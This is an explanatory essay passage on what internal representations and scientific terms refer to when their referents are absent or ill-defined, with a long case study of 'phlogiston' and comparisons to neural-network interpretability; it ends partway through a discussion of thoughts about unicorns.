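# What an internal representation refers to when science recognises no such thing

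## What does it mean to say what an internal state is about?

An internal representation is a state inside a brain or machine that stands for something and that the system uses as standing for it. Neuroscientists use such states to explain how a rat finds its way to food, and computer scientists use them to explain how a trained neural network tells dogs from cars. Usually the state stands for something familiar, such as a place or a horse. But sometimes what it seems to stand for does not exist, or the nearest match is a mixed collection that no science has a name for, or the match changes with the circumstances. It is then unclear what, if anything, the state is about, and how far the scientific ontology, the list of kinds of things that current science accepts, should guide the answer.

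Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, traces the modern form of the problem to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, who singled out "aboutness", or intentionality, as the peculiar feature of thoughts. A thought can be about an apple in a closed rucksack, a mountain in Tibet, the future explosion of the sun or Harry Potter, and physics and biology offer no obvious model for a relation that can hold with all of these. What makes a given state represent one thing and not another? Shea calls this the content question, and it matters outside philosophy too. Psychologists, for example, dispute whether infants represent other people's beliefs or merely keep track of their behaviour. Such disputes often continue even when both sides agree about what the infants respond to and how they act, because the two sides share no theory for determining content from those facts.

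### Vehicle, content and referent

Ordinary talk of "what a state represents" does not distinguish between vehicle, content and referent. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing. The content is what the vehicle represents, including how it represents things as being. The referent is the thing, property or kind in the world that the representation picks out, if there is one.

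Cells in a rat's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, fire according to where the animal is, and the rat relies on them to work out a route to food. The firing is the vehicle, the content is that the rat is at a certain spot, and the referent is the spot itself. If the wrong cells fire, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses the food. Shea finds this capacity for error one of the most puzzling things about representation, because whether the firing is correct depends on where the rat actually is, yet that location seems to make no difference to how one cell's activity drives the next.

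In an image classifier, a network trained to sort photographs, the vehicle might be the activation of one artificial neuron, or a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of many neurons' activity. Its content might be that a dog's head is present, and its referent would be the property of being a dog's head. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, tend to use the word "feature" for both the vehicle and what it represents. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential interpretability papers, in which features are sometimes parts of the network, joined by weights, and sometimes things in the picture, such as a dog's snout or the colour red. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that this double usage hides two research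 questions: which contents a network represents, and which of its internal states carry them.

A representation's content is also distinct from its referent. "The morning star" and "the evening star" pick out the same planet but present it differently. A person who hopes to meet a unicorn has a hope with definite content, although there is no unicorn for it to pick out. A representation with content but no referent is called an empty representation. Emptiness is different from misrepresentation, in which a state represents things as being some way that they are not. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a slinking cat. Cats exist and the state has its usual content, but it misrepresents the paper as a cat.

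### Three families of theory

The first family of theories fixes content by what causes a state or correlates with it. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and smoke about fire, because the age or the fire is certain, or at least likely, given the sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces current interest in the idea to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe, who was dissatisfied with theories based on resemblance. A photograph of Judy also resembles her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph only of Judy, apparently because she played the right causal role in producing it. In 1981, Fred Dretske proposed a stricter version, in which a state carries the information that something is the case only if the probability of that thing is 1, given the state and suitable background conditions. Most later writers require less than certainty.

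The second family of theories, called teleosemantic, starts from function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function, because only that explains why natural selection kept hearts. On Dretske's later view, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan looks instead at the state's consumer, the part of the system (or another animal) that acts on it. Shea illustrates Millikan's version with the honeybee's dance. Bees that have watched a dance fly a certain distance and direction, and the dance represents the condition under which that flight benefited their ancestors, such as nectar being 400 metres away towards the sun.

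On a third approach, a whole set of states represents a part of the world because their structures match. Distances between marks on a map mirror distances between places, and the rat's hippocampal cells may form a map in a similar sense. Paul Churchland has argued that a set of representations of faces picks out particular people because the similarities among the representations mirror the similarities among the faces. But matches of structure are easy to find, and Shea judges the approach far too liberal on its own, though he keeps it as one ingredient of a theory.

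The same weakness appears in machine learning. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that large models are converging on a shared representation of reality, on the grounds that different models increasingly represent the same inputs as similar. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that two models can share a geometry even if nothing in that geometry determines what either one represents. They add that many of the reported agreements disappeared when a follow-up study corrected for chance matches, which become more common as models grow.

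### The disjunction problem

Correlation is the easiest of these relations to measure, and most experiments on brains and networks start with it. But correlation alone cannot explain how a state could misrepresent something. Fodor (1984) gave the classic statement of this problem in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, and Ryder (2009) presents it in *Problems of representation II* using Fodor's example. On a dark night, a cow causes the state that normally occurs when a horse is present. Anyone would call this a mistake, because the state means "horse" and the animal is a cow.

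But suppose that a state represents whatever it correlates with best. Say it has occurred a hundred times, ninety times in front of a horse and ten times in front of a cow at night. Given the state, the probability of a horse is 0.9, while the probability of "a horse, or a cow at night" is 1. In general, for any state R and any two conditions S and T,

P(S or T | R) ≥ P(S | R),

so the longer description never does worse. By the rule, then, the state means "horse or cow at night". The animal in the field is a cow at night, and what looked like a mistake turns out to be correct. The same reasoning absorbs every further error as soon as it occurs or could occur, and the content grows into a long string of alternatives, a disjunction, that is never false. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

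Dretske first tried to solve the problem by giving special standing to a learning period. While the learner is acquiring the state, a teacher makes sure that only horses produce it, and that settles its content. If a cow triggers the state afterwards, it does so falsely. Fodor replied that no sharp line divides learning from later use. His more damaging objection was that Dretske considered only what did trigger the state during training, and not what would have. A cow wandering past on a dark night would have triggered it then too, so training had linked the state to "horse or cow at night" all along. One could add that the teacher would have corrected the learner, but then the teacher's intentions fix the content, and they are themselves representations that need explaining. The same difficulty arises for a classifier trained on labelled photographs. Its labels are something like a teacher,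 but the people who wrote them already had the concept of a horse.

Counting only causes that operate in normal conditions would exclude dark nights, but which conditions are normal seems to depend on what the state represents. Ryder notes that recognising a tuba takes good light while recognising a star takes darkness, so one has to know the content before one can list the conditions. Normal conditions also would not settle which link in the causal chain the state represents. A car's fuel gauge correlates with both the petrol in the tank and the current in the wire behind the dial. Similarly, seeing a horse in normal conditions involves the animal, the light reflected from it and a pattern on the retina.

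The answer he developed after 1984 is that a state's content is fixed by the causal link on which its other links depend, but which does not depend on them. Cows at night trigger the state only because horses do and the two look alike in the dark, whereas horses would trigger it even if cows never did. The state is therefore about horses. The proposal is ingenious but has drawn many counterexamples. A blow to the head, for instance, can trigger a state whether or not horses do. He conceded that his condition was sufficient for content but not necessary, which, Ryder observes, takes away much of the proposal's interest.

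### How function is meant to bring error back

A function sets a standard that a state can fail to meet. A diseased pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it. If a state can have the function of indicating horses in the same sense, it keeps that function when a cow sets it off at night. The error would then be the mismatch between the horse it has the function of indicating and the cow that is there.

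Fodor compared a thermometer with a coin to show how much representation depends on function. The height of a thermometer's column varies with the air temperature if the tube is sound, and people readily call a faulty thermometer's reading wrong because they know what thermometers are for. The diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies with both the air temperature and the person's body temperature. There is no answer to which of these it represents and which is interference, because the coin's diameter is not for measuring anything.

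A thermometer gets its function from its makers, so a theory of content needs a source of function that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. The usual candidate is selection. In Ryder's example, a mutation makes a type of visual neuron sensitive to edges. Animals with the mutation see better and leave more offspring, so the neuron spreads because it carries information about edges. When a bright flash triggers one of these neurons, it falsely represents an edge, because responding to flashes did not help the neuron spread.

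This makes error possible again, but it does not always settle whether an error has occurred. Dretske himself described marine bacteria that are harmed by oxygen and carry tiny magnets, which pull them down towards oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can pull them up into water where the oxygen kills them. The bacteria have misrepresented their surroundings if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured the magnets because they indicated oxygen-free water by indicating the field's direction, so their history fits both descriptions. The frog's prey detector raises a similar difficulty that has been debated much more heavily.

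A second worry is that the standard theories make content depend on history. Suppose lightning in a swamp happened to assemble an exact molecular duplicate of a living person. On these theories, this "Swampman" would have no contentful states, because nothing about him was selected for anything, although he would behave just like the original. Shea accepts that he would have none at first, but argues that learning from feedback would soon supply the right sort of history. Artificial systems also have no evolutionary past, and Landau and Keren draw on Shea's reply to argue that training and stable patterns of successful use could give a network's states functions, and so content.

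### Carrying information, being usable, being used

Scientists can make different claims when they report that a brain area or a network layer "represents" something. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts these claims into three levels without ranking one above another.

At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about, meaning anything it statistically depends on. Heart rate represents excitement at this level, and every layer of a network represents the network's input. A cell in the primary visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one simultaneously represents an edge in the image, a boundary between objects and a bit of texture. The disjunction problem applies fully here, since no state can misrepresent. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the scene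 will reach left for a cup on the right, yet their visual states depend on the scene as strongly as anyone else's.

Level 2 requires that the information be usable, meaning that it is relevant to the system's goals, in a format that later processing could exploit, or both. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but a simple readout cannot extract it. Later visual areas hold the same information in a form that a weighted sum of their activity can recover. Researchers test for this with a decoder, or probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen property from internal states. Error becomes possible at this level. Baker and colleagues consider the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces, and suppose that an electrical outlet that looks like a face produces exactly the same response as a face. At Level 1, the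 region correctly represents "a face or a face-like object". If its task is assumed to be identifying other people, the response to the outlet is a mistake. But the researcher supplies that assumption, and a different description of the task would give a different verdict.

At Level 3, a state counts as a representation only if the system uses it, so that it affects later processing or behaviour. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many parts of its nervous system carry information about the motion. Area MT, a region of the visual cortex, is a better candidate for representing the direction because interfering with it changes the monkey's decisions. Similarly, electrical stimulation of the fusiform face area produces face-like experiences, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. For a language model, the equivalent evidence is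 that altering an internal state predictably changes the output.

Considering how a state is used also changes how we understand error. When a hand closes on thin air, this suggests that some internal state guided it as if an object were there. Baker and colleagues treat hallucinations the same way, without requiring the state to depend on a present object. Someone wearing prism glasses has sound information but misuses it. Even so, evidence of use does not by itself fix content, because an experimenter can show that a state drives an action without knowing under what description the state represents its object.

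If a representation is something that a system uses to stand for something else, evidence for one must reach Level 3, and much published evidence does not. Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference. Some placed their own thinking about representation at a higher level than their published claims, and nobody placed it lower. A report that a network "represents" some odd property may therefore mean only that a probe could find that property in the network.

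Horses, edges and temperatures at least exist, and people had words for them before anyone looked inside a brain or a network. Four kinds of case lack that advantage:

- The referent is fictional: a thought about Harry Potter has rich content, and its thinker never supposed that there was such a boy.
- The referent is gerrymandered: a classifier's state tracks "husky or wolf, on snow", whose instances have no unity apart from the system that groups them.
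- The referent depends on context: one and the same vehicle stands for different things in different tasks or surroundings.
- The referent is absent: chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they believed in and that does not exist.

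## What, if anything, did "phlogiston" refer to?

Most eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. No such substance exists, yet chemists used the word for about a century, largely agreed on when to apply it, and made correct predictions with it. "Phlogiston" is a word in a public theory rather than a state inside a brain or a network, but it raises the same puzzle about reference, and philosophers have worked out the possible answers in more detail for such words than for any brain state. They also know from modern chemistry which substances the chemists were actually handling, so ignorance of the facts cannot explain why they still disagree.

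### What the theory explained

Johann Becher and Georg Stahl developed the phlogiston theory in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries. They held that everything combustible contains phlogiston. According to the theory, burning wood releases its phlogiston as flame and leaves ash behind. A heated metal releases it less visibly and leaves a powder that chemists called calx and would now call an oxide. Rusting was thought to be a slow version of the same change, and animals were thought to breathe out phlogiston. Air could supposedly absorb only a limited amount of it, which explained why a candle goes out, and a mouse suffocates, in a sealed jar.

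The process could also be reversed. Charcoal burns almost without residue, so phlogiston chemists took it to be very rich in phlogiston and expected that heating a calx with charcoal would put the phlogiston back and restore the metal. Heating with charcoal does restore the metal, and smelters had long made metal from ore this way. Schurz and Votsis (2014), in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, point out that the theory also had some success in predicting what happens to metals in acids. It thus gave a single account of wood fires, rust, respiration, smelting and the formation of salts. Modern chemists still group these processes together but explain them differently.

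The weak point of phlogiston theory was weight. A hundred grams of zinc turn into about 124 grams of calx, although according to the theory the zinc has lost phlogiston. Some chemists answered that phlogiston was lighter than air, but, as Rivat (2025) observes in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, they had no independent way to test this. In the 1780s Antoine Lavoisier argued instead that a burning substance takes up oxygen from the air, so no special substance is needed to account for combustibility.

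The English chemist Joseph Priestley had isolated oxygen in 1774 by focusing sunlight on the red calx of mercury, but he explained it using the phlogiston theory. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, quotes his judgement that the gas was "five or six times better than common air" for breathing and burning. Priestley thought both processes released phlogiston into the air, so he reasoned that a gas that supported them so well must start with none and have the most room for it, and he called it "dephlogisticated air". A theory of reference therefore has to account for both terms. Most philosophers want to say that "phlogiston" refers to nothing, but also that Priestley was talking about oxygen when he called the gas in his jar "dephlogisticated air".

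Such cases matter to the debate over scientific realism, the view that a theory's success is good evidence that it is at least roughly true. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed a dozen or so theories that had been successful in their day but whose central terms, he argued, referred to nothing. The list included phlogiston, caloric (a fluid of heat), the ether that was supposed to carry light, and the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy. If the central terms of successful theories have so often referred to nothing, the success of current physics is weak evidence that electrons exist. Stanford (2003) adds that the realist's inference undermines itself. If success shows that today's theories are true, many past theories must have been radically false despite their success, and that removes the reason for trusting success. Realists therefore have a motive to find referents for old terms, which is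 a reason for caution when a theory of reference supplies them.

### Reference by description

On a descriptive theory, a term refers to whatever uniquely fits the description that its users associate with it. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, offered a general method for extracting such a description from a new scientific theory. One takes everything the theory asserts about phlogiston, puts a variable in place of the word, and lets the word name the one thing that satisfies the result:

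phlogiston = the x such that T(x).

Here T(x) is the claim that combustible things contain x, that x leaves them when they burn, that air absorbs x, and so on. Nothing satisfies all these conditions, so "phlogiston" is empty. "Dephlogisticated air" is also empty if it means air from which phlogiston has been removed. If it means only air that contains no phlogiston, it applies to every sample of air, including the stale air in which candles go out.

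If a term refers only to what fits its whole description, "phlogiston" refers to nothing, which is the result most people want. But then "electron" as physicists used it around 1900 would also refer to nothing, because early experimenters took electrons to have a definite position and momentum at all times, and quantum mechanics has shown that they do not. J. J. Thomson, who measured the mass-to-charge ratio of the particles in cathode rays, would have discovered nothing. Using less of the description helps only up to a point because, as Rivat notes, a thin description may fit several things that otherwise have nothing in common. We could also accept a near fit, but we would have to decide how near is enough without first checking which old terms deserve to be kept.

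### Reference by causal contact

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam proposed that causal contact determines what a word refers to instead. Someone points at a sample and says "let's call this sort of thing gold". The word then refers to whatever kind the sample belongs to, even if the speaker is wrong about its properties. Later speakers inherit the referent by picking up the word from earlier ones. If the thing is unobservable, the speaker points at its effects, and the term refers to whatever causes them.

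This means Thomson was referring to electrons, but it also gives "phlogiston" a referent. If "phlogiston" means whatever causes combustion, it refers to oxygen, and phlogiston exists. Nola (1980) objected that the Kripke-Putnam theory leaves no room for researchers to introduce a term in good faith and later discover that it refers to nothing, which plainly happens in science.

In 1982, replying to Laudan's list, Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg suggested that "ether" had referred to the electromagnetic field, since the field plays the causal role that physicists had assigned to the ether in explaining light. Laudan answered that they had confused a shared problem with a shared subject matter. Aristotle explained the fall of a stone by its natural place, Descartes by vortices, Newton by gravity and Einstein by curved space-time. If terms with the same explanatory task had the same referent,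 all four would have been talking about the same thing. The planet Vulcan is an even clearer example. Astronomers posited it to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which general relativity later explained without an extra planet. If causal role alone determined reference, "Vulcan" would refer to the curvature of space-time.

Causal contact also links a term to too many things at once. The sample in Priestley's jar was oxygen, but it was also a gas, an element and, if impure, a particular mixture. Philosophers call the difficulty of saying which of these kinds he named the *qua* problem. A fire also has many causes, including the fuel, the oxygen, the spark and the tendency of the fuel's atoms to give up electrons. Similarly, the fuel gauge correlates with both the petrol and the current in the wire. Rivat gives an example from physics. Galileo attributed the fall of bodies to "heaviness",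 but pointing at a falling stone doesn't establish whether the word refers to a property of bodies near the Earth's surface, a force between those bodies and the Earth, or the curvature of space-time. Any of these might be the cause, depending on how much of the situation one takes in.

The usual repair is to put some description back. Hao adapts an example from Berent Enç, in which a gardener finds his lettuces destroyed and gives the name Snowwhite to whatever did it. Next morning his teacup is broken. He cannot sensibly assert or deny that Snowwhite broke it unless he has formed some idea of the culprit, say from teeth marks on the leaves. Stathis Psillos built this requirement into a rule:

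a term refers to x if and only if x causes the phenomena and D(x),

where D describes how x is supposed to cause them. Oxygen fails the test for "phlogiston" because it comes out of the air and joins the fuel, whereas phlogiston was supposed to leave the fuel and enter the air.

Psillos relied on scientists to put enough into D to single out a term's referent, but not so much that nothing fits. Putnam had proposed a principle of the benefit of the doubt, which allows reasonable corrections to a false description. He thought it covered Bohr's mistakes about the electron but not the phlogiston chemists' mistakes. Hao objects that Putnam gave no criterion for telling reasonable corrections from unreasonable ones. In *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, Cummiskey (1992) holds that a term is empty if later research finds nothing even roughly similar to the metaphor that guided its use.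 By that standard, "phlogiston" might refer after all, because the guiding metaphor was of something leaving a metal as it turns to calx, and the metal's atoms do give up electrons.

Hao's own solution is to add the details of the experiment to the description, which makes it exactly true. Electrons do not in general have a definite position and momentum, but they can be described that way at the resolution of a cloud chamber, an early device that made their tracks visible. The instructions for building one still work. Similarly, Priestley's method still produces oxygen, and a candle still burns fiercely in it, so "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen when he used the term for the gas he had collected. But no experimental setting makes it true that a combustible substance contains phlogiston and releases it.

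These are the verdicts most people want, but they depend on which beliefs go into the description. Hao includes the belief that fuel releases phlogiston but leaves out Priestley's belief that his gas was good for breathing because it could absorb phlogiston. Rivat instead draws the boundary by evidence. The chemists had good evidence that burning involves an exchange, but none that settled its direction. A term such as "principle of inflammability" could therefore have referred if they had left open whether the fuel emits or absorbs the thing exchanged. Stahl and his followers did not leave this open, which is why "phlogiston" fails to refer on Rivat's account.

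### When reference varies between uses

In work published in 1978 and 1993, Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific term can have several ways of picking out its referent, and that different utterances draw on different ones, so the term need not refer to the same thing every time. When Priestley breathed some of his new gas and reported that his chest felt light and easy for some time afterwards, "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen, because he was talking about the gas he had just inhaled. But the term referred to nothing when he explained that dephlogisticated air is what remains once the phlogiston has left ordinary air, because there his theory fixed the reference.

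Kitcher decides how a term refers on a given occasion by asking which reading best explains why the speaker said what he did. This fits the historical record better than giving the same answer for all of Priestley's writings. It explains how Lavoisier could learn from Priestley's experiments while rejecting his theory, without implying that Priestley believed in oxygen.

Kitcher's account has trouble with sentences in which a speaker both points to a sample and applies a theory. Suppose Priestley points at a jar and says that a candle burns brightly in this gas because it is dephlogisticated air. He is also applying his theory, so the grounds for saying that he referred to oxygen seem about as good as the grounds for saying that he failed to refer. Worse, if he reasoned from the gas in the jar to his theory, he would change the subject halfway through without noticing. Kitcher can reply that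 people sometimes equivocate without knowing it. But an interpreter who knows modern chemistry will be tempted to count Priestley's true sentences as about oxygen and his false ones as about nothing, and then the assignment of referents explains very little.

### Partial reference

Where nothing settles which of several things a term picks out, one can accept that result and work with it. Field (1973), in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference*, did so for Newton's word "mass". Special relativity has two quantities where Newton had one. A body's rest mass, m₀, is the same for every observer, while its relativistic mass, mᵣ, grows with its speed v:

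mᵣ = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. Take a body with a rest mass of 1 kg that moves at 0.6 of the speed of light. The square root is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so its relativistic mass is 1/0.8 = 1.25 kg. At the speed of an airliner the two quantities differ by only about five parts in ten trillion, and no Newtonian had any occasion to choose between them.

Newton's beliefs also do not settle which quantity "mass" referred to, because each candidate makes one of his central principles true and the other false. He held that momentum is mass times velocity. In relativity, this is true of relativistic mass, which gives the body a momentum of 0.75c in kilogram units, but false of rest mass, which gives 0.6c. He also held that a body's mass does not depend on its speed, which is true of rest mass but false of relativistic mass. Field concluded, in the words of the Routledge Encyclopedia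 of Philosophy, that "mass" as Newtonians used it "partially refers to both".

His rule for truth then runs as follows. A sentence is true if it comes out true whichever candidate one assigns to "mass", false if it comes out false whichever one assigns, and otherwise neither true nor false. Logicians know this method as supervaluation, and Smith and Brogaard describe its use for names whose exact boundaries are vague. Two sentences about the moving body show how it works:

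- "Its mass is more than half a kilogram" is true, because both 1 kg and 1.25 kg are more than half a kilogram.
- "Its mass is exactly 1 kg" is neither true nor false, because it is true of the rest mass and false of the relativistic mass.

The rule also allows a conjunction to be false when neither of its parts is false. "Momentum is mass times velocity" and "mass does not depend on speed" are each neither true nor false, but their conjunction is false because neither candidate referent of "mass" makes both parts true. This seems right for Newtonian mechanics, which is false as a whole, although much of what Newtonians said with it was true.

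If rest mass is the only serious candidate for what Newton's "mass" referred to, then he referred to it all along and the indeterminacy disappears. According to Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, physicists had increasingly dropped relativistic mass in the preceding fifteen years and used "mass" for rest mass alone. Petkov defends the older practice in *On Relativistic Mass*, arguing that mass measures a body's resistance to acceleration and that this resistance grows as the body approaches the speed of light. But Field's two quantities are both well defined whichever one physicists call mass, and it would be odd if a change in textbook usage three centuries later settled what Newton was talking about.

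The candidates for what "phlogiston" referred to are less tidy. Henry Cavendish for a time identified it with "inflammable air", the gas given off when a metal dissolves in acid, which we now call hydrogen. Electrons are another candidate. If these are the two candidates, then on Field's rule "phlogiston has negative weight" is false, while "a metal gives up phlogiston when it turns to calx" is neither true nor false, because it holds of electrons but not of hydrogen. *Partial reference, scientific realism and possible worlds* (2014) contrasts Field's approach with Christina McLeish's later one, which allows a term to partially refer and partially fail to refer. McLeish's version suits Priestley's mixed sentences well, but it is less useful to a realist, because a possible failure to refer prevents most positive statements about phlogiston from being plainly true.

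### What survives in the transfer of electrons

Some philosophers look for continuity in the relations between things rather than in the things themselves. John Worrall, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, says of the shift from Fresnel's theory of light to Maxwell's that "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content". Schurz and Votsis look for similar continuity in chemistry by comparing the two accounts of each reaction, shown here in simplified form.

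| Reaction | Oxygen theory | Phlogiston theory |
|---|---|---|
| Heating a metal in air | metal + oxygen → metal oxide | metal (calx + phlogiston) + heat → calx + phlogisticated air |
| Dissolving a metal in acid | metal + acid → salt + hydrogen | metal (calx + phlogiston) + acid → salt (calx + acid) + phlogiston |

Lavoisier and the phlogiston chemists agreed about which substances went into a reaction and which came out, but disagreed about which of them were compounds. Lavoisier thought a metal was a simple substance and its calx a compound, while the phlogiston chemists thought the reverse.

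Modern chemistry adds electron transfer, which neither side knew about. When zinc burns, each atom passes two electrons to an oxygen atom. When zinc dissolves in acid, each atom passes two electrons to hydrogen ions, which pair up and escape as gas. In both reactions something leaves the zinc, and in the acid it ends up in the inflammable air, where Cavendish thought the phlogiston had gone. Schurz and Votsis therefore match dephlogistication with donating electrons and phlogistication with accepting them.

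To show that this is more than a lucky resemblance, Schurz, in *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence*, appeals to a theorem. Let φ be an expression of the old theory, such as "is rich in phlogiston". The old theory must tie φ to a typical reaction R in each of at least two kinds of circumstance A:

in circumstances Aᵢ, φ(x) ↔ Rᵢ(x).

A chemist who has seen how a metal reacts in moist air can then predict how it will react in hydrochloric acid, where nobody has tried it. Observation alone would not support the prediction, because the two circumstances differ in kind. Now suppose that a later theory yields the same predictions, and does so by way of its own theoretical description of the metal. Given some mild further conditions (for example, that a sample's inner nature implies nothing about what chemists will choose to do with it), the later theory must contain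 an expression φ* such that

φ(x) ↔ φ*(x)

throughout those circumstances. For phlogiston-richness, φ* is electropositivity, the tendency to give up electrons.

The noun "phlogiston" gets no such counterpart. The experiments gave evidence about whether a substance was rich in phlogiston or had lost any, but not about what phlogiston itself was like. In Schurz's terms, the chemists were right about the outer structure of dephlogistication, meaning its causal relations to what they could observe, but wrong about its inner structure, which they took to be the departure of a special substance. He compares them to physicists today, who have better evidence that protons exist than that quarks compose them. Newton's "mass" also fits the scheme, with two counterparts that agree wherever Newtonian physics worked but differ at high speeds.

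The theorem answers one worry about structural theories, that matching structures are too easy to find. The match must be made through the same samples and the same tests, and a theory that invents a separate cause for each effect does not qualify. Schurz's example is Aristotle's physics, which has a different cause for each kind of motion. The theorem leaves open whether such a correspondence is reference. Schurz writes that dephlogistication "indirectly refers" to the donation of electrons, but he proves only that one can reassign the expression in this way and keep the old theory's successful claims true. Nobody had heard of electrons until the 1890s, and anyone who ties reference to what speakers had in mind will say that the correspondence explains the chemists' success without making them refer to anything. Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*,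 is willing to count some of the theory's central terms as referring, but he doesn't think much depends on it. He thinks the theory partly captured the causal structure of the world, and that realists should defend that claim instead.

### Should chemists have kept phlogiston?

The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang has argued that chemists gave up phlogiston too early and would have done better to keep it for a while alongside oxygen. Lavoisier's theory also had large errors. He believed that all acids contain oxygen, which hydrochloric acid does not, and he explained the heat of a fire by caloric, which chemists later abandoned too. Chemists also lost some explanations when they adopted his theory. Phlogiston chemists could attribute the shine and malleability of metals to the phlogiston they believed all metals contained, whereas Lavoisier treated each metal as a separate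 element and had no common cause for these properties. Chemists now explain them by electrons that move freely through the metal. Chang suggests that a surviving phlogiston theory might have led chemists sooner to chemical energy and to the links between chemistry and electricity.

Hao attributes to Chang the view that operational stability fixes what a term applies to. Chemists could reliably turn metals into calx and back again, so by this standard there is a good case that "phlogiston" referred. Hao finds the standard too weak, since it would give "phlogiston" in 1770 much the same standing as "electron" in 1900. Geoffrey Blumenthal and Ladyman also dispute Chang's history, replying that there were several phlogiston theories by the time chemists abandoned them, and that the theories' mounting problems gave chemists good reason to do so. It is hard to know what chemistry would have looked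 like had it kept phlogiston. But even if Chang is right about the history, "phlogiston" may not have referred to anything, since a concept can be a useful research tool without referring.

### Can a neural network's features be empty?

Votsis (2025), in *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*, compares how scientists repair bad concepts with how engineers improve the variables in a neural network. He distinguishes empty concepts, which correspond to nothing real, from seemingly empty ones, which contributed something true to a theory's success. He mentions phlogiston as a seemingly empty concept, but his worked example is caloric. In the caloric theory, a hot body expands because caloric particles repel one another and raise the pressure inside it. If we replace caloric with kinetic energy and repulsion with molecular collisions, the explanation keeps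 the same structure, in which added heat raises the pressure and higher pressure increases the volume.

Votsis uses "feature" to mean a measured variable in the data, or a new variable that an algorithm computes from others, not a direction in activation space. Features in his sense are measurable by definition, so he finds it unclear whether they could be empty in the way that concepts can. They can still be mistargeted, meaning they measure something other than what the researcher intended. He proposes borrowing a remedy from the history of science, where astronomers improved the concept of a planet by adding the Earth and removing the Sun and Moon.

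Phlogiston chemistry suggests that measurement offers less protection than this. Priestley tested the quality of air by mixing a sample with nitric oxide over water and noting how much the volume shrank. He took the result to show how much more phlogiston the air could absorb. It was a good test, but it measured oxygen. A descriptive theorist will say that Priestley measured oxygen while using an empty concept, and a causal theorist that his concept referred to oxygen and he misdescribed it. Distinguishing an empty concept from a mistargeted one therefore requires choosing a theory of reference. The same holds for a vehicle inside a network. Measuring an artificial neuron's activation to many decimal places establishes that its activity varies, but not that anything in the world corresponds to its content.

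### How the options compare

Everyone in this dispute agrees that metals give up electrons when they burn, that no special substance carries combustibility, and that Priestley's jar contained oxygen. They disagree about what it takes for a word to refer, and the evidence on that question is largely intuitions about cases. In *Saving the intuitions*, Votsis (2011) observes that the three dominant theories of reference rest on conflicting intuitions, and that philosophers have usually picked one theory and dismissed the intuitions that clashed with it. The description of what the chemists responded to and how they used their words stays the same whichever theory we choose, which is some reason to give that description first. But nobody could specify what "dephlogistication" had been tracking without the theory of electrons, so in this case the description itself draws on the current scientific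 ontology.

| Option | Verdict | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Phlogiston" is empty, and so is "dephlogisticated air" if it means air that has lost its phlogiston | Early uses of "electron" come out empty too |
| Causal contact alone | "Phlogiston" refers to oxygen or to some other cause of burning | Terms can hardly ever fail to refer, and pointing does not select one cause |
| Cause plus description (Nola, Psillos, Hao) | "Phlogiston" is empty; "dephlogisticated air" can refer to oxygen | No agreed rule for how much description counts |
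| Kitcher | "Dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen in some uses and to nothing in others | Mixed uses have no clear referent, and hindsight may drive the choice |
| Field | A term partially refers to each candidate, as "mass" does to rest mass and relativistic mass | Many ordinary sentences are neither true nor false, and someone must list the candidates |
| Structural correspondence (Schurz, Ladyman) | "Dephlogistication" corresponds to the donation of electrons; for Schurz, "phlogiston" alone has no counterpart | Correspondence may explain success without amounting to reference |
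| Chang | "Phlogiston" has a claim to refer, because chemists' operations with it were stable | Usefulness and repeatable results may not be enough for reference |

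## Can a state be about something that does not exist?

The phlogiston chemists were handling real metals and gases, and philosophers can argue about which of these they referred to. Someone who thinks about a unicorn has no such sample. The thought still has a definite content, since it differs from a thought about a dragon and may lead a child to look for a unicorn at the zoo.

In 1957 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm used such thoughts to argue that aboutness cannot be a physical relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories puts the argument simply. The sun can shine on a garden only if both exist, and the same goes for any other physical relation. But Billy can love Santa and hope to meet a unicorn, although neither exists. Philosophers who want a physical account of the mind have to find a fault in this argument, and they have proposed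 several.

### Why causes and correlations do not reach unicorns

Correlation fails here for a simple mathematical reason. Let R be the state of someone's brain and let U record whether a unicorn is present. The mutual information between them, which measures how much one reveals about the other, is

I(R; U) = H(U) − H(U | R),

where H(U) is the uncertainty about U and H(U | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. There are no unicorns, so U always has the same value, both uncertainties are zero, and so is the information. Dretske's stricter rule fares no better, since the probability of a unicorn given the state is 0.

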